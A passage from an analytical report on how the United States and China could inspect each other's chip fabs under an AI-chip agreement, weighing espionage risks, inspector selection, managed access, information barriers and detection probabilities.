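The law does not define "intelligence", but Tanner notes that it relies on a concept of national security that includes economic and technological matters, so a process recipe could easily count as intelligence. The phrase "in accordance with the law" would then protect an inspector only if another law forbade the request and a Chinese court was willing to enforce that law.

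Analysts also disagree about the duty the law places on companies. An early draft named enterprises among those who had to help, while the final text refers only to organisations. Tanner thought this softened the duty but might make little difference in practice. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish briefing on the law, thinks the drafters chose the broader word to leave nobody out. On her reading, an inspector on leave from SMIC would have a duty to help as a citizen, and SMIC would have its own duty as an organisation.

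The law's wording may matter less than this argument suggests. Carlsson says the law changed little in practice for Chinese citizens, who already found it hard to refuse to help because of the party-state's power over them. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as writing down existing practice. If this is right, an intelligence officer could still visit a fab inspector at home and ask about Intel's newest production line, even if Beijing had exempted inspectors from Article 7. An exemption would still help, because an unwilling inspector could cite it, but Washington couldn't rely on it.

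This does not mean that most Chinese inspectors would be spies. Intelligence officers presumably never contact the great majority of Chinese citizens. But inspectors would be among the very few Chinese citizens allowed inside a leading-edge American fab, which would make them obvious people for those officers to approach.

American inspectors would have divided loyalties too. *Executive Order 12333* (reproduced by the U.S. Department of Defense), the main presidential order on US intelligence, gives the intelligence agencies the job of informing foreign, defence and economic policy, and requires all government departments and agencies to "cooperate fully". That duty applies to agencies, not to every citizen, so an engineer on leave from Intel could probably refuse the CIA more safely than a Chinese engineer could refuse the Ministry of State Security.

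However, many of the most likely American inspectors would work for the government. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which absorbed the Cold War inspection agency in 1998, is part of the Defense Department. BIS staff know a lot about the equipment in Chinese fabs because they enforce the export controls on those fabs. Sandia National Laboratories has chip engineers who don't work for a commercial competitor, but they make chips for nuclear weapons.

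The US government has long said that it doesn't spy to give American companies a commercial advantage, but this wouldn't reassure SMIC much. The US government treats the origin of SMIC's equipment as a national security matter, so an American official could pass on information about it without breaking that promise.

### How likely is a spy on the team?

Suppose each inspector independently has a 5% chance of working for an intelligence service. The 5% is an assumption, and nobody outside the services could know the true figure. The chance that a group of n inspectors includes at least one spy is then:

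1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>

This is 18.5% for a team of four and 92.3% for a pool of fifty. It would be 99.3% for a pool the size of ABACC's, which has 98 inspectors.

The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption. The assumption in the last row isn't absurd for a hostile government. In 1985, a US Senate committee reported that American intelligence considered about a quarter of the Soviet staff at the UN Secretariat to be intelligence officers.

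| Chance that each inspector is a spy | At least one in a team of four | At least one in a pool of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 92.3% |
| 25% | 68.4% | over 99.9% |

Vetting would have to cut each inspector's chance of being a spy to about 0.2% to bring the chance of at least one spy in a pool of fifty below 10%. No background check could credibly ensure that, least of all one run by the spy's own government.

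The calculation also treats each inspector as a separate case, which is unrealistic because a government that wanted to use its inspectors as spies could order all of them to spy. If it made one decision for the whole pool and had a 5% chance of deciding to spy, there would be a 95% chance of no spies and a 5% chance of fifty. The average is 2.5 spies whether the government decides separately for each inspector or once for the whole pool, but choosing individuals carefully wouldn't help if it decided for the whole pool. Since the host can't tell how the government decided, the access rules have to assume that any inspector may be hostile.

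A larger inspection team is more likely to include a spy but harder for the host to corrupt, because one dishonest inspector can steal a secret and one honest inspector can report a hidden scanner. If the host had a 5% chance of recruiting each inspector independently, its chance of recruiting the whole team would be 1 in 160,000 with four inspectors and 1 in 400 with two. Reducing the team from four to two would lower the chance of at least one spy working for the sending country from 18.5% to about 10%. Two people on the fab floor might therefore be a reasonable compromise.

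### Sending rivals into each other's fabs

Several things made it tolerable for Argentines and Brazilians to inspect each other's plants. Marzo said that the nuclear community in Brazil and Argentina was so small that its members knew all the experts in enrichment or reprocessing. Almost all of these experts worked with ABACC as inspectors or advisers. Enrichment experts from both countries also met about every six months to discuss how to carry out the inspections.

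The chip industry is too big for that kind of familiarity. TSMC alone employs tens of thousands of people, and most American fab engineers have presumably never met anyone at SMIC. Regular meetings between process engineers from Intel and SMIC would also make it easy to leak secrets, and Intel might need an export licence to attend.

ABACC could settle disputes quickly because both presidents wanted it to work. Marzo recalled an operator who refused to give inspectors some information. ABACC told the four members of its Commission, and one of them told his foreign minister, who told the president. The president ordered the people responsible to provide the information, and ABACC had it within a week. A US president who gave TSMC the same order might have to defend it in court, and a president who disliked the agreement might not give the order.

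Inspectors would still have a motive to report violations. Marzo said inspectors were proud to represent their country. An American who found undeclared AI chips in Shanghai would have strong reason to report them, but would also have more reason than an Argentine in Brazil to bring home other secrets.

Fear of retaliation would deter spying less than it did in South America, because the United States could not take a recipe from SMIC as useful as one stolen from Intel. One fix is to restrict each side differently. The rules in Arizona would focus on protecting process knowledge, and those in Shanghai would forbid American inspectors to pass serial numbers to export-control officials. A third-country inspector on each team could report breaches of either set of rules.

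The rules for surprise visits would also need to change. Argentines didn't need a visa to enter Brazil, so ABACC could get two Argentine inspectors to an enrichment plant there about three days after calling them up, and the operator learned of the visit only when they arrived. A Chinese inspector who had to apply for a visa before each trip to Arizona would give the fab weeks of warning. Both governments could avoid this by issuing multiple-entry visas when they approve an inspector.

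### Who picks the names?

ABACC's two member governments propose its inspectors, an arrangement that worked partly because both wanted the outside world to take the agency seriously. Marzo said he had never felt pressure from either government. But the US and Chinese governments would each be tempted to nominate the people best able to collect secrets.

Each country would probably have to nominate its own inspectors, since only the home government has the records to check a nominee's past. The two countries could still draw each team by lot from the approved list, though this would hinder urgent spying much more than spying that can wait. Suppose one of fifty Chinese inspectors is an etching specialist with a list of questions from SMIC. The specialist has a 4/50 = 8% chance of being on any given team of four, so Chinese intelligence couldn't count on getting this person into a particular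 fab at a particular time. But over twelve visits, the chance of at least one trip is 1 − 0.92<sup>12</sup> ≈ 63%.

### The people who understand fabs work for fabs

ABACC tries to pair an inspector who specialises in safeguards with one who knows how to run or design the type of plant being inspected. Marzo explained that the safeguards specialist focuses on the books and measurements while the other looks for undeclared changes to the plant. The home countries keep paying the inspectors' salaries, and ABACC pays for travel and a generous daily allowance.

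This was tolerable partly because most of the plants were small and weren't competing for the same customers. If the United States and China copied the arrangement, the plant expert inspecting TSMC's fab in Arizona might be on SMIC's payroll, and TSMC would be letting a competitor's engineer study its fab.

Experts without such ties would be hard to find. No public count of them appears to exist, but a handful of companies employ most of the people who know how to run a leading-edge process. Chinese engineers with experience of EUV production have mostly gained it abroad, at companies such as TSMC and Samsung, and American officials would trust these engineers least. If, for example, one expert in ten would take the job and the host accepted half of those, each country would have to approach 50 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 1,000 experts to fill a pool of fifty.

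Retired engineers could serve as inspectors, but they can still advise a competitor. University staff are another possibility, though campus cleanrooms mostly run older processes and many professors do research for chipmakers.

A better fix might be to use fewer experts. An accountant or a trained technician can read serial numbers, count scanners and compare wafer logs with purchase records. The team would need a process engineer only for harder questions, such as whether a production line that looks idle has been running at night. Inspectors with less expertise would understand less of what they saw, which would help protect secrets but make a disguised line easier to miss.

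#### What may they do afterwards?

ABACC's inspectors go straight back to their jobs, and Euratom's former officials must report new jobs for two years. Neither arrangement would be strict enough for fab inspectors, because the DRAM recipe that CXMT allegedly took in 2016 was apparently still useful seven years later. A US–China agreement could bar former inspectors from working for or advising chipmakers and their suppliers for five years, and pay them in return. Paying fifty former inspectors $200,000 a year each would cost $50 million over the five years, far less than Samsung's alleged losses.

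But a paid ban would make recruitment even harder. After five years away, a mid-career engineer's skills would be out of date, so the offer would appeal mainly to people close to retirement.

The inspector's home government would also have to enforce the ban. California courts generally won't uphold a contract that stops someone from working for a competitor, so the United States would probably need a new law. China would have to police its own chipmakers, some of which are partly state-owned. The host could at least demand yearly declarations of where former inspectors work, and suspend visits if one was working for a competitor.

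### Approving and rejecting inspectors

Euratom's one-time consultation is tolerable because a member state with a serious complaint about an inspector can take it to people it deals with every day. A one-time approval would be risky between the United States and China, because an inspector whom Washington approved in 2028 might take a research grant from CXMT in 2030. The two governments could approve inspectors for two years at a time and require them to report new jobs, funding and close personal ties. If approvals expired on different dates, neither government could empty the other's list of inspectors just before an inspection by refusing renewals.

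A right of objection works fairly well for the IAEA because the agency can draw on inspectors from many countries, so a host that rejects a few leaves plenty of others. In a two-country system, every replacement would come from the same rival. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) describes how the targets of Chinese espionage responded to Article 7 by scrutinising Chinese citizens and companies in general. An American official could follow the same reasoning and reject every Chinese nominee, and Beijing could reject every American who had ever held a security clearance. If each host turned down four out of five nominees, the other side would need to put forward 250 names to get 50 inspectors.

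One fix would be to limit rejections as American courts do in jury selection, where each side's lawyers may dismiss a few potential jurors without giving a reason but must justify any further objections. Each government could reject, say, ten inspectors a year without explanation and would have to give evidence to a joint panel to reject any more. Neither could reject a person on grounds that applied to all of the other country's citizens. The host would then have to admit some people it distrusted, which it could reasonably accept only if the fab was safe to show them.

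### Escorts and the host's own spies

Escorts would probably carry over better than any other rule, because they depend on the host's self-interest rather than trust. An engineer from a US fab would watch a Chinese inspector at least as closely as a Brazilian operator watches an Argentine inspector.

A rival's escorts would have more reason to obstruct inspectors, though. At Brazil's enrichment plant on a navy base, ABACC relied on the usual two-hour limit on delay. According to Marzo, a surprise inspection went ahead even if no official from the national authority turned up. A fab agreement could set a similar limit and make escorts record each refusal and the reason for it.

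Escorts also give the host's intelligence service a chance to get to know the inspectors. Inspectors with personal ties to the host country would be especially exposed. Carlsson says that foreign citizenship doesn't reliably protect people from Chinese pressure, since the authorities can use family or property in China against them. She also reports that China's leadership regards people of Chinese descent with other passports as Chinese. Her example is Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who, the authorities claim, took back his Chinese citizenship.

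Many engineers in the American chip industry were born in China or Taiwan. Excluding them because of their ancestry would be unfair and would deprive the inspection teams of many of their Mandarin speakers. It would be better to ask every nominee about close relatives, property and debts in the host country, and to assign those at serious risk of pressure to work in their own country. Inspectors would also need a way to report recruitment attempts without automatically losing their jobs, because a blackmailer could exploit their fear of dismissal.

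Local staff are another weak point. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals employed by American firms in China to assist intelligence agencies. An American inspection office in Shanghai should therefore probably bring its own interpreters and technicians.

ABACC already has a good defence against leaks about surprise visits. When Marzo's Argentine colleague planned one in Brazil, he told Marzo, a Brazilian, only that it would happen within about four weeks. Marzo didn't learn the date until the inspection was over, so he couldn't have warned the plant. American and Chinese planners could easily do the same, and would probably want to.

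### Secrecy duties and a shared employer

ABACC leaves each country to punish its own inspectors for leaks. That was tolerable while Brazil and Argentina valued their partnership more than anything an inspector was likely to steal. But a Chinese inspector who gave Intel's recipe to the Ministry of State Security might be following Chinese law, and a court in Beijing would be unlikely to convict. The US government might likewise promote an American inspector who told BIS where SMIC had bought a scanner.

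A US-China agreement would have to state that an inspector who passes confidential information to their own government has also leaked it. Inspectors could report whether a declaration was accurate and leave the supporting details in files at the fab. Some of the penalty for a leak should also fall on the inspector's government, for instance by cancelling its next few inspections. Leaks would be hard to prove, so a joint panel might remove an inspector on reasonable suspicion but require much stronger evidence before penalising a state.

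Euratom instead makes inspectors employees of a shared institution. This works because the EU has courts that its members obey, and because no single country controls an official's career. A US–China inspectorate would have two members and no neutral majority. Its Chinese staff would still have families in China, and Carlsson notes that the duty to help the intelligence services applies to citizens abroad.

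Higher pay would make inspectors less likely to sell secrets. Marzo said ABACC's officers earned about twice the average salary for similar positions in Brazil and Argentina, which he thought encouraged independence. But higher pay wouldn't make it much easier for an inspector to refuse an order from home.

A joint inspectorate could hire inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, and give them long contracts and a pension that neither government could stop. It could also arrange for former inspectors and their families to settle in a third country. That would give inspectors a real chance to refuse an order, but Beijing might well see it as an invitation to defect.

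### Would inspectors from neutral countries be safer?

If espionage were the only concern, inspectors from neutral countries would probably be safer, provided those countries had no advanced chip industry. A Swiss inspector would have no legal duty to help Chinese or American intelligence and no employer at home that wanted TSMC's recipe. A spy service would have to recruit the inspector, which takes time and could fail or become public.

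SMIC would gain the most, because a Swiss inspector would have no duty to tell BIS anything about SMIC's equipment. The inspectorate could announce that the declared scanners were present without saying where they came from.

But two rival services could both try to recruit the same neutral inspector. If each had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.97<sup>2</sup> ≈ 5.9%, slightly more than the 5% assumed earlier for a national inspector. A small country might also have trouble detecting either service, and its nationals can have relatives or property in China too. The main advantage of neutral inspectors is that neither Washington nor Beijing could order the whole pool to spy.

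Countries with many fab experts are less suitable sources of neutral inspectors. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are US allies, and all have companies that could use what an inspector learned. A Samsung engineer might be more dangerous to TSMC than a Chinese engineer, because Samsung could put a leading-edge secret to use sooner. The inspectorate would therefore mostly have to recruit neutral inspectors with general technical training and teach them about fabs.

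### Have nuclear inspections already solved the problem?

Baker is more optimistic about letting inspectors near secrets. He calls a problem manageable if states adopted a nuclear arms control system that faced a problem at least as hard, and the system worked. Letting inspectors near secrets meets this test, because states have let them near centrifuges, missiles and warheads.

Some of the fears Baker describes were commercial. Japan wanted especially strict secrecy rules for IAEA inspectors. The nuclear-armed states offered to open their civilian plants to the agency, which reportedly helped persuade other countries that inspections wouldn't put them at a commercial disadvantage. According to a 1998 IAEA report that Baker quotes, there had been no substantiated case of the agency improperly disclosing safeguards information since 1970, and no government had complained of one.

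This is good evidence that fear of industrial espionage doesn't make inspections impossible, but weaker evidence about how much inspectors leaked, since the IAEA was describing its own record and leaks can go unnoticed. A problem can also pass Baker's test because of one successful agreement, even if fear of exposing secrets helped defeat another, as it did with the biological weapons protocol.

The precautions that Baker lists, such as escorts, covers and equipment checks, have little to do with choosing trustworthy people. They would restrict a spy about as well as an honest inspector. If they are what made it safe enough to let inspectors get close, better selection rules alone wouldn't make it safe enough in a fab.

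Baker says only that similar worries could arise about chipmaking machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, share Baker's optimism about data centres. They argue that an inspector there would see little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which the inspector came to check. They mostly leave fabs to other researchers, but fabs are clearly among the sensitive sites where, they warn, inspectors may unintentionally notice more than their task requires.

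Harack and colleagues also point out that an inspection gives away no secrets if the other side's spies already know everything it would reveal. Chinese hackers and recruiters have probably obtained some of what an inspector would see in Arizona. But American officials can't know how much, so they would find it hard to rely on this argument.

Sceptics doubt that the United States should sign such an agreement. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi, supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes formal limits on AI. As warnings, it cites Japan and the Soviet Union. Japan left the interwar naval treaties in 1934 and built freely, after other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes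 in history.

According to the R Street Institute, AI would be even harder to limit because it has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, and a research programme that obeys the rules looks the same as one that breaks them. The institute also doubts that the right people are negotiating. It notes that Beijing sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise to talks with the Biden administration, and it objects to the US Treasury leading the current talks.

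These objections are about cheating, and the institute doesn't discuss spying by inspectors, but the risk of espionage strengthens its case. If China left an agreement after five years, the United States could resume making unrestricted chips, but Chinese engineers would still know what the inspectors had told them. The United States would risk losing secrets from the first visit, while the benefits would depend on years of Chinese compliance.

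The historical cases support the sceptics less than they seem to. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so Soviet cheating supports inspections at least as much as it undermines agreements. Japan gave formal notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, whose limits lasted until the end of 1936, so the other navies had some warning. AI models can't be measured by tonnage, as warships were, but lithography scanners are large, expensive and fairly easy to count in a declared fab, though finding an undeclared fab would be harder.

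Baker suggests starting with a limited system that governments can expand, as the IAEA did when it moved from research reactors to all declared nuclear facilities. The United States and China could begin with fabs that make older chips, where a leak would do much less harm. Before letting inspectors into a leading-edge fab, they would find out whom each side nominates, how often each host objects, and whether anyone tries to recruit an inspector.

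## How could a fab limit what inspectors see?

Choosing inspectors carefully wouldn't be enough for the United States and China, so their fabs would also have to limit what any inspector could learn. A fab could cover its screens, keep visitors to a fixed route and use instruments for some of the inspection. But covering a screen to hide a recipe can also hide a violation.

### When does monitoring reveal too much?

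Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem as a bargain between two states. One could secretly build weapons, and the other wants to be sure that it doesn't. Both would save money by agreeing to a limit, but an agreement that relies on inspections has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worth trying.
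- **Security:** inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to cheat. Transparency sets a minimum value for τ and security sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In the model, a cheater pays a cost k and has a chance λ of getting the new weapon before the other side can respond. Having the weapon is worth G more to the cheater than being caught and punished. S is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, and it comes from what both save by not arming. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating doesn't pay when:

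[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the weapon or because it fails and the monitors notice. For illustration, let λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1. If G is 40, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 3, so τ must be at least 22%. If G is 80 instead, τ must be at least 67%.

A cap on AI chips would probably need less intrusive inspections than a complete ban, because a little cheating would change the balance of power less. Coe and Vaynman point out that, for the same reason, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

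In this theory, if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The two states could monitor more closely, and they would never need a 100% chance of detection. The obstacle is all the other information that inspectors learn.

How much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check depends on which secrets are in the same place as the thing they inspect. In a fab, the recipe is harder to protect because it is in use on the same machines that inspectors count. Scanners are easier to monitor because they are large and there are few of them. But chips are small, and a line that makes permitted chips can also make forbidden ones, so more monitoring is needed.

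The model's security requirement covers only information that would help in a war or an arms race. Etching knowledge gained at an Arizona fab would count if it helped China make more AI chips after an agreement collapsed. The requirement wouldn't cover a technique that only made phone processors cheaper, even though Intel would want to protect it.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure Germany stayed weaker. Limits on large warships were easier to agree on because countries could check compliance by ordinary spying. SMIC's position is a bit like Britain's, since inspections would show how much it depends on foreign machines.

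These cases are good evidence that governments worried about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome, because a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can say it fears espionage.

Harack and colleagues argue that the trade-off also depends on how specific the information is. A method that proved compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid the trade-off. They also note that a host can easily show that a declared object exists but will struggle to show that no undeclared one does. So covers barely interfere with counting 20 declared scanners but make it much harder to rule out an undeclared twenty-first.

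### A visit to a fab with 20 scanners

Managed access already has a standard legal form in nuclear inspections. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024), which Britain and the IAEA signed in 2018, lets Britain request managed access to protect commercially sensitive information and say in advance where it may want it. However, these arrangements can't stop the IAEA from doing what it must to resolve questions about whether Britain's declaration is correct and complete. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the same site.

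A fab agreement could use similar rules. The following visit is hypothetical.

Two inspectors arrive at a fab that has declared 20 scanners. They leave their phones, watches and notebooks in a locker and put on the fab's cleanroom suits. They draw lots to choose five scanners, and staff then have two hours to cover control screens and the labels on wafer boxes. The inspectors walk a fixed route past all 20 scanners to count them, stopping at the chosen five to read each one's identification tag, examine its seals and check its wafer counter. They write the results on numbered forms, and each side keeps a copy. Afterwards, in an office outside the cleanroom, they review footage from cameras that show only the scanners' loading ports, where wafers go in and out.

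Each of these measures makes some part of the inspection less reliable:

| Measure | Secret it protects | Check it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | Layout, bottlenecks and the choice of other machines | Searching for undeclared scanners and rooms |
| Covered screens | Recipe settings | Confirming what a machine is doing |
| Covered labels | Customers and unreleased products | Matching wafers to a declared chip |
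| No personal devices | Anything a camera or recorder could capture | Proving what the inspectors saw if the host disputes it |
| Host-supplied clothing | Images or samples that inspectors could smuggle out | Talking privately, since the host could hide a microphone in a suit |
| Serial-number check using a new tag | The route by which a machine reached the fab | Comparing the machines with the manufacturer's sales records |
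| Seals | The inside of closed machines and rooms | Knowing what staff did when they broke a seal for repairs |
| Narrow-view cameras | Neighbouring machines and staff | Spotting wafers that take another route |
| Wafer counters | Chip designs and process settings | Knowing whether the counted wafers were of a permitted type |

Some of these problems have fairly easy fixes. Inspectors could pick their suits at random from a rack, which would make it harder for the host to give them one with a microphone. After arriving, they could also choose one door or production bay off the fixed route. The host would then have two hours to cover what was inside, which is enough time to hide a screen but not to remove a scanner that weighs many tonnes. Any cover would have to fit closely, like those used on warheads under New START.

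Serial numbers are harder to protect. Inspectors could read each scanner's number once, attach a tag that breaks if anyone removes it, and read only the tag on later visits. But American officials could learn where SMIC got a machine from even one reading. A neutral accountant could instead compare the numbers with ASML's sales records and report only how many didn't match. SMIC might still refuse, because a mismatch could reveal that it had bought a machine through an intermediary.

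Seals work only on things that stay shut. Engineers often service a working scanner, so they would soon break a seal on its main panel for legitimate reasons. Seals would be more useful on the loading port of an idle scanner, the door of an unused bay or the casing of a wafer counter.

Wafer counters would also reveal the average number of passes per wafer. If the 20 scanners record 1,728,000 passes in a month and the cleanroom exit records 60,000 finished wafers, the average is about 29. The counters could instead feed a device that reports only whether output is below an agreed ceiling, say 80,000 wafers. An inspector could still estimate the total passes from the number of scanners, assuming they were busy, but would learn only that the average was above about 22 per wafer.

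### How many scanners should inspectors check?

Checking only some of the scanners exposes less of the fab on each visit, but may miss a violation. Suppose the host has altered two of its 20 scanners so that their counters skip some wafers. If inspectors check n of N scanners at random and k of them are altered, the chance of checking at least one altered scanner is:

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 20, k = 2 and n = 5, there are 15,504 possible groups of five scanners, and 8,568 of them contain neither altered scanner. The chance of checking at least one altered scanner is therefore 1 − 8,568 / 15,504 = 44.7%.

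This assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered scanner when they check one. If covers make them miss the alteration half the time, the chances are much lower:

| Inspection plan | Every check works | Half of checks work |
|---|---|---|
| One visit, 5 scanners | 44.7% | 23.7% |
| One visit, 10 scanners | 76.3% | 44.1% |
| Four visits, 5 scanners each | 90.7% | 66.1% |

Covers that halve the reliability of each check greatly reduce inspectors' confidence, but inspectors can regain some of it by visiting more often. To exceed 95% confidence in a single visit, they would have to examine 16 of the 20 scanners, even if every check were perfect.

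More visits also mean more exposure, since inspectors would examine an average of 20 × (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 14 different scanners over four visits. The figures for four visits also assume that each visit draws a new random sample and that the host leaves the altered scanners as they are. The dates would have to be secret, because a host that knew them could repair the counters the day before a visit.

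Exemptions can weaken an inspection more than covers do. Suppose a fab has 20 scanners, two of them altered, and the host may exempt four because they are making something sensitive for a customer. If the host exempts both altered scanners, inspectors cannot find either, however many of the other 16 they check and however often they return. Letting the host claim exemptions after scanners are drawn for inspection is no better, because it could exempt any altered scanner that was drawn.

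One solution is to forbid the host from exempting the same scanner on two visits in a row. The host could still exempt both altered scanners on the first and third visits, but on the second and fourth they would be among the 16 open to inspection. Checking five of those 16 gives a 54.2% chance of finding at least one altered scanner, and the chance over two such visits is 79.0%. The rule would sometimes expose a customer's secret to a check, so the host would need to schedule its most sensitive work around it or rely on covers.

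### A device that only answers yes or no

Nuclear scientists have tried to avoid the trade-off with an information barrier, a device that makes a secret measurement and shows inspectors only an agreed result. The best-developed example comes from the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to verify plutonium from nuclear weapons. Inspectors couldn't take ordinary measurements because the composition and amount of material in a warhead are military secrets (*Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, 2026).

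Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the negotiators considered trying to prove that an object was a warhead but settled for checking that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium. That was technically easier and posed less risk to secrets. Fab inspectors could similarly verify the number of wafers without trying to identify every chip.

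*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how the device would work. Staff put a sealed container into a shielded chamber, where detectors measure the neutrons and gamma rays coming from it. A simple computer uses the measurements to check whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons, and whether there is more plutonium than an agreed minimum. Inspectors see only a yes or no for each check.

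The rest of the design keeps the measurements from leaking. The computer has no hard drive and holds secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The software is stored on read-only chips, the only controls are simple switches, and metal shielding blocks radio signals. If someone opens the device during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the data.

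The device also has an open mode, in which inspectors can test it on unclassified material and see all the data. The measuring equipment gets no signal indicating which mode is on, so if it works properly in open mode, it should also work properly in secure mode.

Secrecy also made the device harder to repair. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the device gave no information about what was wrong. They suggested letting the host read error codes through a link that could only carry data out of the device.

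A fault in a fab's wafer counter could give the host a week of unmonitored production, and inspectors wouldn't know whether the counter had broken or been sabotaged. An agreement could require the fab to stop using the monitored scanner until the counter worked again. That would give the host a strong reason to keep the counter working, but it would also let an inspecting country disrupt production by building an unreliable counter.

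Inspectors can learn a secret number by asking enough yes or no questions. Suppose they know only that a fab makes between 0 and 100,000 wafers a month. If they can change the ceiling each time, they can ask whether output is above 50,000, then above 25,000 or 75,000 depending on the answer, halving the range with each question. Ten answers would narrow it to 100,000 / 2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 98 wafers. The agreement should therefore fix the ceiling and allow one answer per reporting period.

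An information barrier could also help inspectors check what type of chip a fab is making. Some warhead researchers propose a template method, in which a device compares an object with one that both sides accept as genuine and reports only whether they match. In a fab, the device might compare the pattern on a finished die with that of a permitted phone processor.

The template would be easier to get than a genuine warhead, since inspectors could buy the phone in a shop. But unfinished wafers look different at every stage, and a new product wouldn't be on sale yet. The host would also have to let the device examine the wafers, and a match on one sample wouldn't show whether the unexamined wafers match too.

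### Could either side trust the device?

The host might worry that the device is secretly sending its measurements to the inspectors, and the inspectors might worry that it will show "yes" whatever the host puts in front of it. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that hidden functions in the electronics or software could do either. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device, because whoever was last alone with it could have changed it.

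*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a solution. The two countries design the device together, and the host checks several identical copies to make sure none will leak secrets. The inspectors then choose one copy at random to use and take at least one other home to examine thoroughly. The copies they take home have never measured anything secret, so the host can release them without revealing secrets.

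Suppose the host supplies ten wafer counters, and the inspectors use one and take two others home to take apart. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will find out. The host has the best chance of cheating undetected if it rigs three. The chance that the inspectors use a rigged counter and take home two honest ones is then (3/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) = 17.5%, while the chance that they take home at least one rigged counter is 53%. This assumes that the inspectors recognise a rigged counter when they take it apart, and that the host can't alter the counter they use after they choose it.

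The first assumption is doubtful for a device with modern chips. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), nobody can yet fully inspect digital hardware with parts smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. The researchers instead built an information barrier from analogue electronics and used it to tell highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium.

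This problem is especially awkward for a fab agreement, because the country being inspected may be very good at hiding things in chips. But counting wafers is much simpler than measuring plutonium. A light beam across the loading port and an old-fashioned counter with large, visible parts might be enough, and both sides could fully understand how the device works.

According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), New START avoided most of this problem by allowing inspectors only basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object wasn't nuclear. The paper argues that measuring warheads directly would require stricter checks on the equipment.

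Shea writes that the United States and Russia were close to a model agreement under the Trilateral Initiative by November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest. The working group found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. Russian scientists later built a version of the device, and a demonstration followed in 2009. But no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an agreement, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, so the technology has never been tested against a host with a warhead to hide.

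### Monitoring from outside the cleanroom

Keeping inspectors out of the cleanroom would protect more secrets than covering its machines. Negotiators in the Trilateral Initiative considered a similar approach for plants that would turn weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Inspectors would monitor everything that entered or left, and go inside under managed access once a year to check that nothing had accumulated and that nobody had made an undeclared opening. Shea says the negotiators thought this would be practical only if both sides agreed on the building's plans before construction.

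At a fab, inspectors could count blank wafers going into the cleanroom and finished wafers coming out. Over any period, the numbers should balance:

Blank wafers in = finished wafers out + scrapped wafers + increase in unfinished wafers

A fab that starts 60,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one holds about 180,000 unfinished wafers at any time. If the host can overstate that stock by 5% without anyone noticing, it can hide 9,000 wafers. At 60 large AI dies per wafer, that is 540,000 dies, before subtracting defective ones.

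The host can't repeat this trick every month, because it would have to overstate the stock by more each time. The 9,000 hidden wafers would be 1.25% of the 720,000 the fab started in a year. The Trilateral negotiators planned their samples assuming that a loss of about 1% of the monitored material could matter strategically, so the error would be slightly too large by their standard. A chip agreement would need its own figure, based on how many hidden chips would matter.

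The balance also depends on an honest count of scrapped wafers. Inspectors could watch the fab crush them, but by counting them, inspectors would also learn something about how well the process was working.

Remote instruments could cover the time between visits. If a host made forbidden chips on a scanner for one week a year, there would be only about a 4 × 7 / 365 = 7.7% chance that any of four random one-day visits fell in that week. The wafers would stay in the fab for months, but inspectors would find them hard to recognise with their labels covered. A permanent camera or counter would record the whole week.

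Some of these instruments could be very simple. Langner and colleagues describe basic radiation detectors that could confirm that stored plutonium hadn't moved, which would reduce the need to take it out and measure it again. A meter on the power cable of a supposedly idle scanner could do a similar job from outside the cleanroom. An EUV scanner uses around a megawatt when it runs, so the meter would clearly show production without revealing what the scanner was making.

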